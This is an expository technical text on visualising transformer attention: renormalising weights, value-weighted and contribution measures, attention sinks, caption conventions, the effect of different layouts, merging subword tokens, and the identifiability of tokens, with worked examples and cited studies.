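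For very long texts, there may be no full table of attention weights to cut down. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) note that the usual ways of analysing attention need terabytes of memory beyond 100,000 tokens. Their method, Stream, estimates which blocks of tokens matter most to each attending token and keeps only a fixed number of them. Keeping a fixed number always leaves something to draw, even for a head that spreads its attention evenly, whereas setting a minimum weight may leave nothing.

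HeadVis also ignores the first token when it calculates maxima. Its code skips the first row and column of every pattern, and Luger and colleagues tell users to do the same when they prepare data. Including the first row, which has a weight of 1, would give every text the same maximum, so HeadVis could not sort texts by their maxima.

Leaving out the first column changes the display more. If a token's attention weights are 0.90 on the first token and 0.06 on the next highest, HeadVis colours it by the 0.06. That colour is faint, but it represents a weight the head computed. It doesn't show how the other 0.94 was distributed, since a head with weights of 0.06 on many ordinary tokens would produce the same colour.

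### Hiding tokens and rescaling the rest

exBERT's switch for hiding special tokens goes a step further. It also renormalises the remaining weights, which Hoover and colleagues intended to make subtle patterns easier to see. The rule is

new weight = old weight ÷ (1 − total weight of the hidden tokens)

Suppose that a token gives 0.90 of its attention to [SEP] and 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 to three words. Hiding [SEP] multiplies the three remaining weights by ten. The table compares this head with another one that gives [SEP] very little:

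| Attended token | Head A | Head A with [SEP] hidden | Head B | Head B with [SEP] hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.90 | – | 0.10 | – |
| cat | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| sat | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
| mat | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The argument for renormalising is that it keeps the ratios between the words. Head A gives "cat" twice the weight of "sat", which may show what the head attends to when it does attend to words. The new weights are also the ones this head would have computed with the same queries and keys if a mask had blocked [SEP].

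Hiding a token can even correct a false impression that heads are selective. Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the average entropy of attention in LLaMA-3.1-8B was 1.21 with the first token and 2.61 without it. If they used natural logarithms, these values are equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 3 and 14 tokens, respectively. With the first token included, the heads look sharply focused mainly because so many of them focus on that token.

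The argument against is that head A mostly did something else. After renormalisation it looks exactly like head B, which gives "cat" nine times as much attention. Both heads' outputs have the form

output = h × (value of the hidden token) + (1 − h) × (average of the other values)

where h is the hidden weight and the average uses the renormalised weights. The picture therefore describes a real part of the output, but leaves out the factor 1 − h, which is 0.10 for head A and 0.90 for head B.

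Because h varies from row to row, renormalising can also reverse a comparison within one plot. Suppose one token gives 0.90 to [SEP] and 0.06 to "cat", and another gives 0.20 to [SEP] and 0.40 to "cat". After renormalisation, the first token's weight on "cat" becomes 0.60 and the second's becomes 0.50. Printing 1 − h beside each row would warn the analyst. A viewer can also hide a token without changing the other weights, as BertViz's sentence-pair filter does.

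Researchers also rescale attention this way when training models, where the choice affects what the model learns. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) uses attention weights to decide how much each token of an answer counts when a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The first few tokens get most of the attention but are usually opening phrases, so the method resets each of them to the average weight and rescales the rest. In a 100-token answer whose first five tokens hold 0.60 of the attention, those five drop to a total of 0.05, and every other weight rises by a factor of about 2.4.

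### Multiplying the weight by the value vector

Whether hiding [SEP] loses anything depends on how much the head takes from it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed drawing this amount directly. They wrote the output of a head for token i as

output = Σ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight on token j, xⱼ is that token's vector, and f turns it into a value vector and then applies the head's part of the layer's output matrix. Each token adds one vector to the sum, and its length is αᵢⱼ × |f(xⱼ)|. A viewer can use this product in place of the weight.

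Returning to head A, suppose that the transformed value vector of [SEP] has a length of 0.1 and those of the three words have a length of 2:

| Attended token | Weight | Length of transformed value | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [SEP] | 0.90 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 31% |
| cat | 0.06 | 2 | 0.12 | 41% |
| sat | 0.03 | 2 | 0.06 | 21% |
| mat | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 | 7% |

"Cat" now has the darkest cell, even though the viewer hides nothing. The last column divides each product by the sum of all the products, so the values add up to 1, as attention weights do. *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times* (2022) rescales the lengths in this way to compare them with ordinary weights.

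Rescaling the products into shares hides the fact that head A is nearly inactive on this token, just as renormalising the weights does. The unscaled products show this because they add up to only 0.29, and the head's output can't be longer than their sum, whereas a head that gave all its attention to one of the words would have an output of length 2. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the same upper limit to explain why attending to tokens with tiny value vectors does almost nothing.

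Kobayashi and colleagues tested the measure on BERT-base with 992 Wikipedia passages, averaging 122 tokens each. [CLS], [SEP], commas and full stops had large attention weights, but their vectors were short, so the products of weight and vector length were generally small. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for [SEP], −0.34 for [CLS], −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens. This supports the view that attention to [SEP] acts as a null operation.

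Among ordinary words, rare words had longer vectors than common ones. The rank correlation between a word's frequency rank and the length of its vector was 0.75, while the correlation between frequency rank and attention weight was 0.06. A plot of weights alone would not show that BERT plays down common words such as "the".

The products also did better than the weights in a test against human judgement. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a German–English translation model and used its attention to guess which source word matched each target word. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with the weights and 25.0% with the products. Two standard alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%. The improvement from using the products was modest, and the choice of layer mattered more. Averaged over all layers, the error rate was 68.5% with the weights and 60.4% with the products.

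HeadVis uses both measures. Its text colours show attention weights, but Luger and colleagues chose the token pairs for its maps by output size, which is the product that Kobayashi and colleagues proposed. A pair that looks pale in the text can therefore still appear on the map. *GlobEnc* (2022) extends the output-size measure to cover the whole encoder layer, not only attention.

### The first token in current models

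Most current chat models read from left to right and have no [SEP], but their first token plays a similar role. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, it received 0.708 of the attention on average across all layers and heads. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone multiplied the attention weights by the length of the value vectors, the figure fell to 0.159. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues, 2026) compared value vectors in five models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families and found that the first token's vector was typically only 0.05 to 0.30 of the usual length.

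It also pointed slightly away from the others, with typical cosines between −0.1 and −0.2. Length alone misses this, because it can't tell a vector that adds to the output from one that subtracts from it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone therefore defined a contribution weight:

contribution = attention weight × (length of value ÷ length of output) × cosine between value and output

For a single head, the contributions in a row sum to 1, but some can be negative. Suppose the weighted value vectors of three tokens are (−0.1, 0), (0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, −0.1), which add up to (0.4, 0). The first token's vector makes up 16% of the total length, but its contribution is −0.25, compared with 0.75 and 0.50 for the other two. LLaMA's first token had an average contribution of 0.142, close to the figure from length alone.

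For tokens other than the first, the ordinary weight is a fair but incomplete guide to contributions. It explained 45% of their variation, and multiplying it by the cosine raised this to 83%. An ordinary heatmap is darkest at the first token, but the weight explained only 8% of the variation there.

To test which measure identifies important tokens, Cunningham and Muça Cirone ranked tokens by each one, set the value vectors of the highest-ranked to zero, and recorded how much worse four models became at predicting text. Zeroing the tokens ranked highest by contribution hurt the models most, and zeroing those ranked highest by attention weight hurt them least. The test somewhat favours measures based on value vectors, since it removes value vectors. It also exempted the first token and others like it from removal. Without that exemption, removing the tokens with the most attention made the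 models fail immediately.

A model may therefore still need a token that contributes little. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone shrank the first token's already short value vector towards zero in layers 2 to 30, and predictions got steadily worse. They suggest that this vector cancels the unwanted drift that many small weights would otherwise add up to. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) likewise treats it as a shared adjustment to the output at every position. Some heavily attended tokens have long value vectors instead, and *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a token can dominate the output at many positions.

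These results favour value-weighted plots for showing how much content a head takes from each token. They don't justify deleting the first token's column without a note, because the model depends on that token in a way neither kind of plot shows.

### What a caption has to state

A reader can correct for most of these choices if the caption reports them. The caption should name the quantity shown (weight, weight times length, or contribution), the values at both ends of the colour scale, and whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. It should also give the text length, any threshold, which tokens are hidden and their share of the attention, and whether the viewer rescaled the remaining weights.

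It is easy to leave out the range of a colour scale, and readers will struggle to guess it. Cunningham and Muça Cirone print attention weights and contributions in alternating rows. Their captions give a range of 0 to 1 for the weights and −0.01 to 0.15 for the contributions, so a contribution of 0.15 has the same colour as a weight of 1. A token that strongly opposes the output also looks like one that barely does, because the contribution range stops at −0.01. Readers could not know either fact without the captions.

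A complete caption could be short, as in this example for an invented plot: "The plot shows attention in GPT-2 small, layer 5, head 1, for one sentence of 28 tokens. The colour scale is linear from 0 (white) to 0.5 (black). The plot omits weights below 0.01 and the first token, which receives 0.62 of the attention on average. The other weights keep their original values." A mid-grey cell stands for a weight of 0.25. If the viewer had renormalised the remaining weights, the same grey in a typical row would stand for an original weight of about 0.1.

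## How token layout affects what is seen

Two viewers can draw the same head with the same weights and colour scale and still give different impressions, because the placement of the tokens determines which weights line up into a shape. Take an invented head from a left-to-right model that reads "The cat sat on the mat". From the third token on, each token gives 0.6 of its attention to the token before it, 0.3 to the first token and 0.1 to itself. "Mat" is an exception and gives its 0.6 to "cat":

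| Attending token | The | cat | sat | on | the | mat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cat | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| sat | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| on | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| mat | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

Four common layouts turn this pattern into different shapes:

| Behaviour | Heatmap | Two columns with lines | Text coloured on hover | Arcs over one row of text |
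|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention to the previous token | Diagonal | Parallel lines | Shading one word behind the mouse | Chain of small arcs |
| Attention to the first token | Vertical stripe | Fan that closes on one point | One word that stays shaded | Nested arcs from the first word |
| "Mat" to "cat" | One cell off the diagonal | Steep line that crosses two strong ones | Visible only from "mat" or "cat" | One wide arc |
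| Attention to itself | Main diagonal | Level lines | Shading under the mouse | Nothing, unless the viewer adds loops |

### Heatmaps favour regular distances

Attention heatmaps are older than the transformer. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) used them to show which English words a recurrent network drew on for each word of its French translation. The English words label the columns, the French words label the rows, and the cells range from black for a weight of 0 to white for 1.

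Word order is similar in English and French, so most bright cells lie along the diagonal. Where the network translated "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the bright cells run along the opposite diagonal, because "zone" matches "Area", "économique" matches "Economic" and "européenne" matches "European". A two-column layout would show the same weights as three lines that all cross each other.

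Bahdanau and colleagues published four of these plots. They picked three at random from test sentences of 10 to 20 words with no unknown words, so the diagonals are better evidence than they would be in hand-picked examples.

In a heatmap, every pair of tokens has its own cell of the same size, so nothing overlaps and distant links look as strong as near ones. But an analyst has to trace a bright cell to two separate labels to see which words it links. The labels also limit how much text fits on the screen. If they are 15 pixels high, a screen 1,080 pixels high has room for 72 tokens. Without labels, a heatmap can shrink to one pixel per token and still show a strong diagonal in a text of 1,000 tokens, but not which words it connects.

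A diagonal appears when a head always attends at the same distance. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, found nine heads in BERT-base that behave roughly like this. On average, four give more than half their attention to the previous token, and five to the next token.

Heads that follow grammar often lack such a shape. Clark and colleagues took each word's most-attended other word as a head's guess at the grammatically related word. For each relation, they compared the best head with a rule that always picks the word at one fixed distance:

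| Relation | Accuracy of the best head | Accuracy of the best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Noun that modifies another noun | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Determiner and its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object and its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |

Choosing the word at a fixed distance works almost as well as the best head for nouns that modify other nouns, so position may explain that head's score, as it did for head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2. The head for direct objects is right far more often than any fixed distance, so its links must span different distances, and they appear on a heatmap as scattered cells. An analyst who scans heatmaps for striking shapes will therefore tend to find heads that follow position and miss some that follow grammar.

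### Distant links get more ink

In two columns, the length of a line depends on how far apart the tokens are. *babi_attention.js*, the script derived from the Tensor2Tensor plot, puts the columns 150 pixels apart and makes each row 22.5 pixels high. By Pythagoras' theorem,

length = √(150² + (22.5 × distance)²)

where the distance is the number of tokens between the two ends of the link:

| Distance in tokens | Length in pixels | Ink compared with a link to the next token |
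|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 152 | 1 |
| 5 | 188 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 270 | 1.78 |
| 20 | 474 | 3.13 |
| 50 | 1,135 | 7.48 |

All lines are two pixels wide, so a link across 20 tokens uses about three times as much ink as an equally weighted link to the next token. A weight of 0.19 at that distance uses as much ink as a weight of 0.6 on the next token.

The difference in ink between the two lines follows from the drawing code alone. It doesn't show that readers overestimate distant links, because both lines have the same opacity and a reader who compares shades would judge them equal. A designer can reduce the difference by widening the gap between the columns. With columns 600 pixels apart, the link across 20 tokens would have only 1.25 times the ink of the short one.

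Lines can also cross, unlike the cells of a heatmap. Two lines cross when their tokens on the right are in the opposite order to those on the left. Parallel lines don't cross, and the lines of a fan meet only at its tip. In the example, the head has 15 weights above zero, and 21 pairs of their lines cross. Both lines have weights of at least 0.6 in only two of these pairs, and each of the two includes the line from "mat" to "cat". The exception therefore stands out more here than it would as a single cell on a heatmap.

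Crossings multiply quickly if a left-to-right head gives some attention to every token it can reach:

| Tokens | Lines | Pairs of lines that cross | Height of the columns in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 21 | 35 | 135 |
| 20 | 210 | 5,985 | 450 |
| 100 | 5,050 | 4.1 million | 2,250 |

Most of these lines would be too faint to see, so the visible clutter depends on how sharply the head concentrates its attention. Screen height is a firmer limit. A screen 1,080 pixels high fits 48 rows, so any link across more than 47 tokens has at least one end off the screen.

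Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension*, offered both layouts in one tool. They judged that lines bring out the strongest links but become cluttered when many weights are high, while a matrix avoids the clutter but shows the strongest links less efficiently. Five doctoral-level students used the tool for 30 minutes and gave their opinions, but Liu and colleagues didn't test which layout led to more accurate readings.

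Neither layout worked for whole paragraphs, so Liu and colleagues added an overview with one coloured bar per sentence and one block per word. Selecting a bar opens the matrix for that sentence, but the analyst has to use the summary colours to choose which sentence to read in detail.

### Coloured text is easy to read but hides the pattern

*CircuitsVis* (Cooney and Nanda, 2023), a library of displays for Python users, prints the text once and colours it when the analyst hovers over a token. In the example, hovering over "on" shades "sat" at 0.6, "The" at 0.3 and "on" itself at 0.1. A few hundred words fit on one screen, and the analyst can read them as ordinary prose.

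However, the screen shows only one row of the attention pattern at a time. The analyst has to hover over several words and notice that the strongest shading moves with the mouse to discover that the head attends to the previous token. Attention to the first token is easier to spot, because "The" stays shaded throughout. The exception at "mat" appears only when the analyst hovers over that word. Checking a text of 100 tokens completely takes 100 hovers, and the analyst has to remember the earlier rows to compare them.

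Colouring every token at once by a summary value means analysts don't have to hover over each one, but it hides some of the pattern. HeadVis initially colours each token by the largest attention weight it gives. In the example, "sat", "on", "the" and "mat" would all be the same colour because the largest weight each gives is 0.6, so the display wouldn't show that "mat" is different.

When tokens are shown as coloured boxes in running text, their prominence depends on word length rather than distance. Each box is as wide as its word, so "information" gets almost four times as much colour as "cat" at the same weight. Line breaks can also separate neighbours. If one line ends with "sat" and the next begins with "on", attention from "on" to "sat" looks like a long jump.

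Some viewers combine text with other displays. *attention visualization*, the documentation of one viewer, describes a main heatmap with thumbnails of the heads, so the analyst can look for a shape first and then read the words. *a push towards interactive transformer decoding* describes a tool with a text overlay in the style of CircuitsVis that also lets the analyst freeze or remove single heads. The analyst can therefore test whether a head matters without leaving the viewer.

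### Arcs and graphs

*Visualizing Transformers for NLP* (Braşoveanu and Andonie, 2020), a survey of about 50 papers, found that matrix charts were widespread. It also singled out graphs, which show tokens as points and attention weights as links between them. Graph viewers differ mainly in where they put the points.

*Dodrio* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) offers several token layouts. One prints the sentence in a single row and draws attention as arcs above it, with opacity showing the weight. This keeps the word order and leaves room for a second set of arcs that shows the sentence's grammar. An analyst can then see whether a head links a verb to its object.

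An arc between two tokens in one row doesn't by itself show which token attends to the other. In a left-to-right model, the later token must be attending to the earlier one, but in BERT it could be either way around. Hoover and colleagues gave this as their reason for repeating the tokens in two columns in exBERT. Arcs also exaggerate distance more than straight lines do. If the arcs are semicircles and the tokens are evenly spaced, a link across 20 tokens uses 20 times as much ink as a link to the next token.

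Dodrio's radial layout puts the tokens around a circle. A head that attends to the previous token appears as short lines along the rim, and a head that attends to the first token appears as a fan. Wang and colleagues recommend this layout for seeing how attention spreads, and they also use it for thumbnails. However, it distorts the distance between tokens. With 40 tokens evenly spaced around a circle 400 pixels wide, a link across 20 tokens is 400 pixels long, but a link across 39 is only 31 pixels long because the last token is next to the first.

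Tokens can also be arranged in a grid, which keeps the sentence readable, or in a force layout, where the analyst can drag them to new positions. Force layouts usually pull linked tokens together, so distance on the screen no longer reflects word order. In the example, "The" would become a hub with many links, but the layout would not show that most of the other links connect tokens that are adjacent in the sentence.

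A graph also depends on its threshold, the smallest weight it shows. At a threshold of 0.5, the example keeps the chain of neighbours and the link from "mat" to "cat", but loses the fan, because the links from later tokens to "The" have weights of only 0.3. Wang and colleagues let the analyst raise and lower the threshold, so the analyst can quickly check whether a shape depends on it.

A graph can show a second quantity alongside attention. Dodrio colours each token by its saliency, a measure of how much it contributes to the model's prediction. In one film review, Wang and colleagues found a head that attends from "it" to "film", although "genre" is much closer to the pronoun. The review praises the film and criticises the genre, so they read this as support for the idea that the model resolves the pronoun by keeping the sentiment consistent. But the link would look the same if the head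 simply attended to the first noun or the subject of the sentence. Reversing the sentiment while keeping the grammar the same would help separate these explanations.

### Rings for layers

DeRose, Wang and Berger (2020), in *Attention Flows*, use the rings of a graph for layers instead of word order. They designed the viewer for versions of BERT that classify text from the final vector of [CLS]. It works as follows:

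1. The viewer places [CLS] at the last layer in the centre.
2. It finds every token to which [CLS] gives more than a chosen threshold in at least one head, and places these tokens on the next ring.
3. It repeats the search for each token on that ring and continues outwards to the first layer.

The rings show which tokens could have reached the classification, and through which intermediate positions. Each ring omits tokens without a link of sufficient weight, which hides diagonal and striped attention patterns. Small line graphs under the tokens restore some of this information by showing whether the attending tokens come earlier or later in the text. The graphs' height shows the number of heads involved, up to three, so three heads and 12 heads look the same.

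Connected tokens may have little influence on each other. If every link on a path has a weight of 0.3, the product is 0.027 after three layers and 0.0024 after five, but the viewer treats the tokens as connected in both cases. DeRose and colleagues accept that a single long path means little, and regard several paths as strong evidence of influence. But by default a link in any of the 12 heads counts, which makes extra paths easy to find. The rings also leave out the value vectors. The display is more useful for comparing models, which was one of its main purposes. It shows the original BERT's links in turquoise and those of a version trained for a specific task in purple, and applies the same threshold to both.

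### Merging the pieces of a word

All these layouts need a label for every row, point or box. When the model splits a word into several tokens, the viewer can label each piece separately or merge the pieces into one word. Clark and colleagues merged them because they wanted to compare attention with grammar, which relates whole words. In their data, BERT split about 8% of words. Their rule has two steps:

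1. For attention to a split word, add up the weights on its pieces.
2. For attention from a split word, take the average over its pieces.

*BERTering RAMS* (2020), a study of what BERT's attention reveals about events and their participants, adopted the same rule. The following invented head, from a model without a mask, reads the three tokens "interpret", "ability" and "matters":

| Attending token | interpret | ability | matters |
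|---|---|---|---|
| interpret | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| ability | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| matters | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Adding the first two columns gives 0.3, 0.9 and 0.6 for attention to "interpretability". Averaging the first two rows then gives the word-level pattern:

| Attending word | interpretability | matters |
|---|---|---|
| interpretability | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| matters | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Both rows still sum to 1. Averaging in both steps would make the row for "matters" sum to 0.7, and adding in both steps would make the row for "interpretability" sum to 2.

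Merging hides the strongest link in the original pattern, 0.9 from "ability" to "interpret", within the 0.6 that the whole word gives itself. A head whose two pieces each gave 0.6 to themselves and 0.4 to "matters" would have the same first row after merging. The two words now also appear to distribute attention similarly, although "interpret" and "ability" distribute it in almost opposite ways. Merging would therefore hide much of what the HeadVis line-width head does, since that head links the parts of split words. The grammar test of Clark and colleagues leaves these links out completely because it counts only a word's attention to other words.

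Adding weights also favours words with many pieces. If a head spreads its attention evenly over ten tokens, a word made of three of them receives 0.3 and an unsplit word 0.1. These totals are correct, but in a word-level plot they look like a preference for the split word. Rare words are more likely to be split, so a head with no preference could appear to favour them. Dividing each word's total by its number of pieces would show that the attention is even.

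exBERT keeps the pieces separate but copies the grammatical label of the whole word to each one. "Interpret" therefore counts as a noun when it is part of "interpretability", although it would be a verb on its own. If all three pieces of a split noun appear among the 50 matches of a search, the histogram counts three nouns where the text has one.

### What the label at a position stands for

A label shows only the input token, although the vector at that position also contains information from other words. Attention heatmaps have had this problem from the start. Bahdanau and colleagues wrote that each vector in their network contained information about the whole sentence, with a strong focus on the words around its own position.

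Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how well a token's label still fits the vector at its position in the layers of BERT-base. They named Vaswani and colleagues, Vig, and Clark and colleagues among the researchers who had linked attention to words without checking this. For their main test, they ran 408 pairs of sentences, 21,723 tokens in all, through the model. They then trained a linear map to estimate the original input vector at a position from the vector at that position in a given layer. An estimate counts as correct if it is closer to the true input vector than to any other in the same text.

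At the last layer, the map recovered the right token in 93% of cases. The texts had between 26 and 92 tokens, so guessing would be right about 1% to 4% of the time. The map only has to pick the token out of one short text, which is easier than picking it out of BERT's whole vocabulary. The input vectors also include position information, which can help to identify them. Brunner and colleagues think position isn't the whole explanation, because earlier research had found that BERT discards much of this information after layer 3.

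They also estimated how much of each vector comes from its own input token. To do this, they measured how sensitive the vector is to small changes in every input token and divided each sensitivity by the total:

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token has a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

These figures are compatible with the 93%. If a position's own token contributes 10.7% in a text of 58 tokens and the other 57 share the rest equally, each of them contributes about 1.6%. The position's own token then stands out clearly and can remain identifiable in the vector, even though the others account for nearly nine-tenths of the sensitivity.

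In a plot of BERT's attention, "cat" is a reasonable label for a position, but a head can also take information from that position that came from other words. Brunner and colleagues found that the closest neighbours contributed most of this information at every depth they compared, although the share from distant words grew in later layers. A link to "cat" in a later layer may therefore reflect information from "sat" or about the whole phrase. It can also reflect something much further away, as the link from "Ivory" to "a" did in Claude Haiku 3.5.

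The percentages may differ in left-to-right models. Training BERT to fill in masked words encourages it to retain information about the word at each position, whereas the last layers of a model trained to predict the next token may retain less information about the current one.

A viewer could reduce the problem by listing the largest contributors, such as "cat 14%, sat 9%, The 5%", when the analyst hovers over a label. The attention weights that most viewers load don't contain these shares. The viewer would have to calculate sensitivities for every position and layer, which takes far more computation than drawing the weights.
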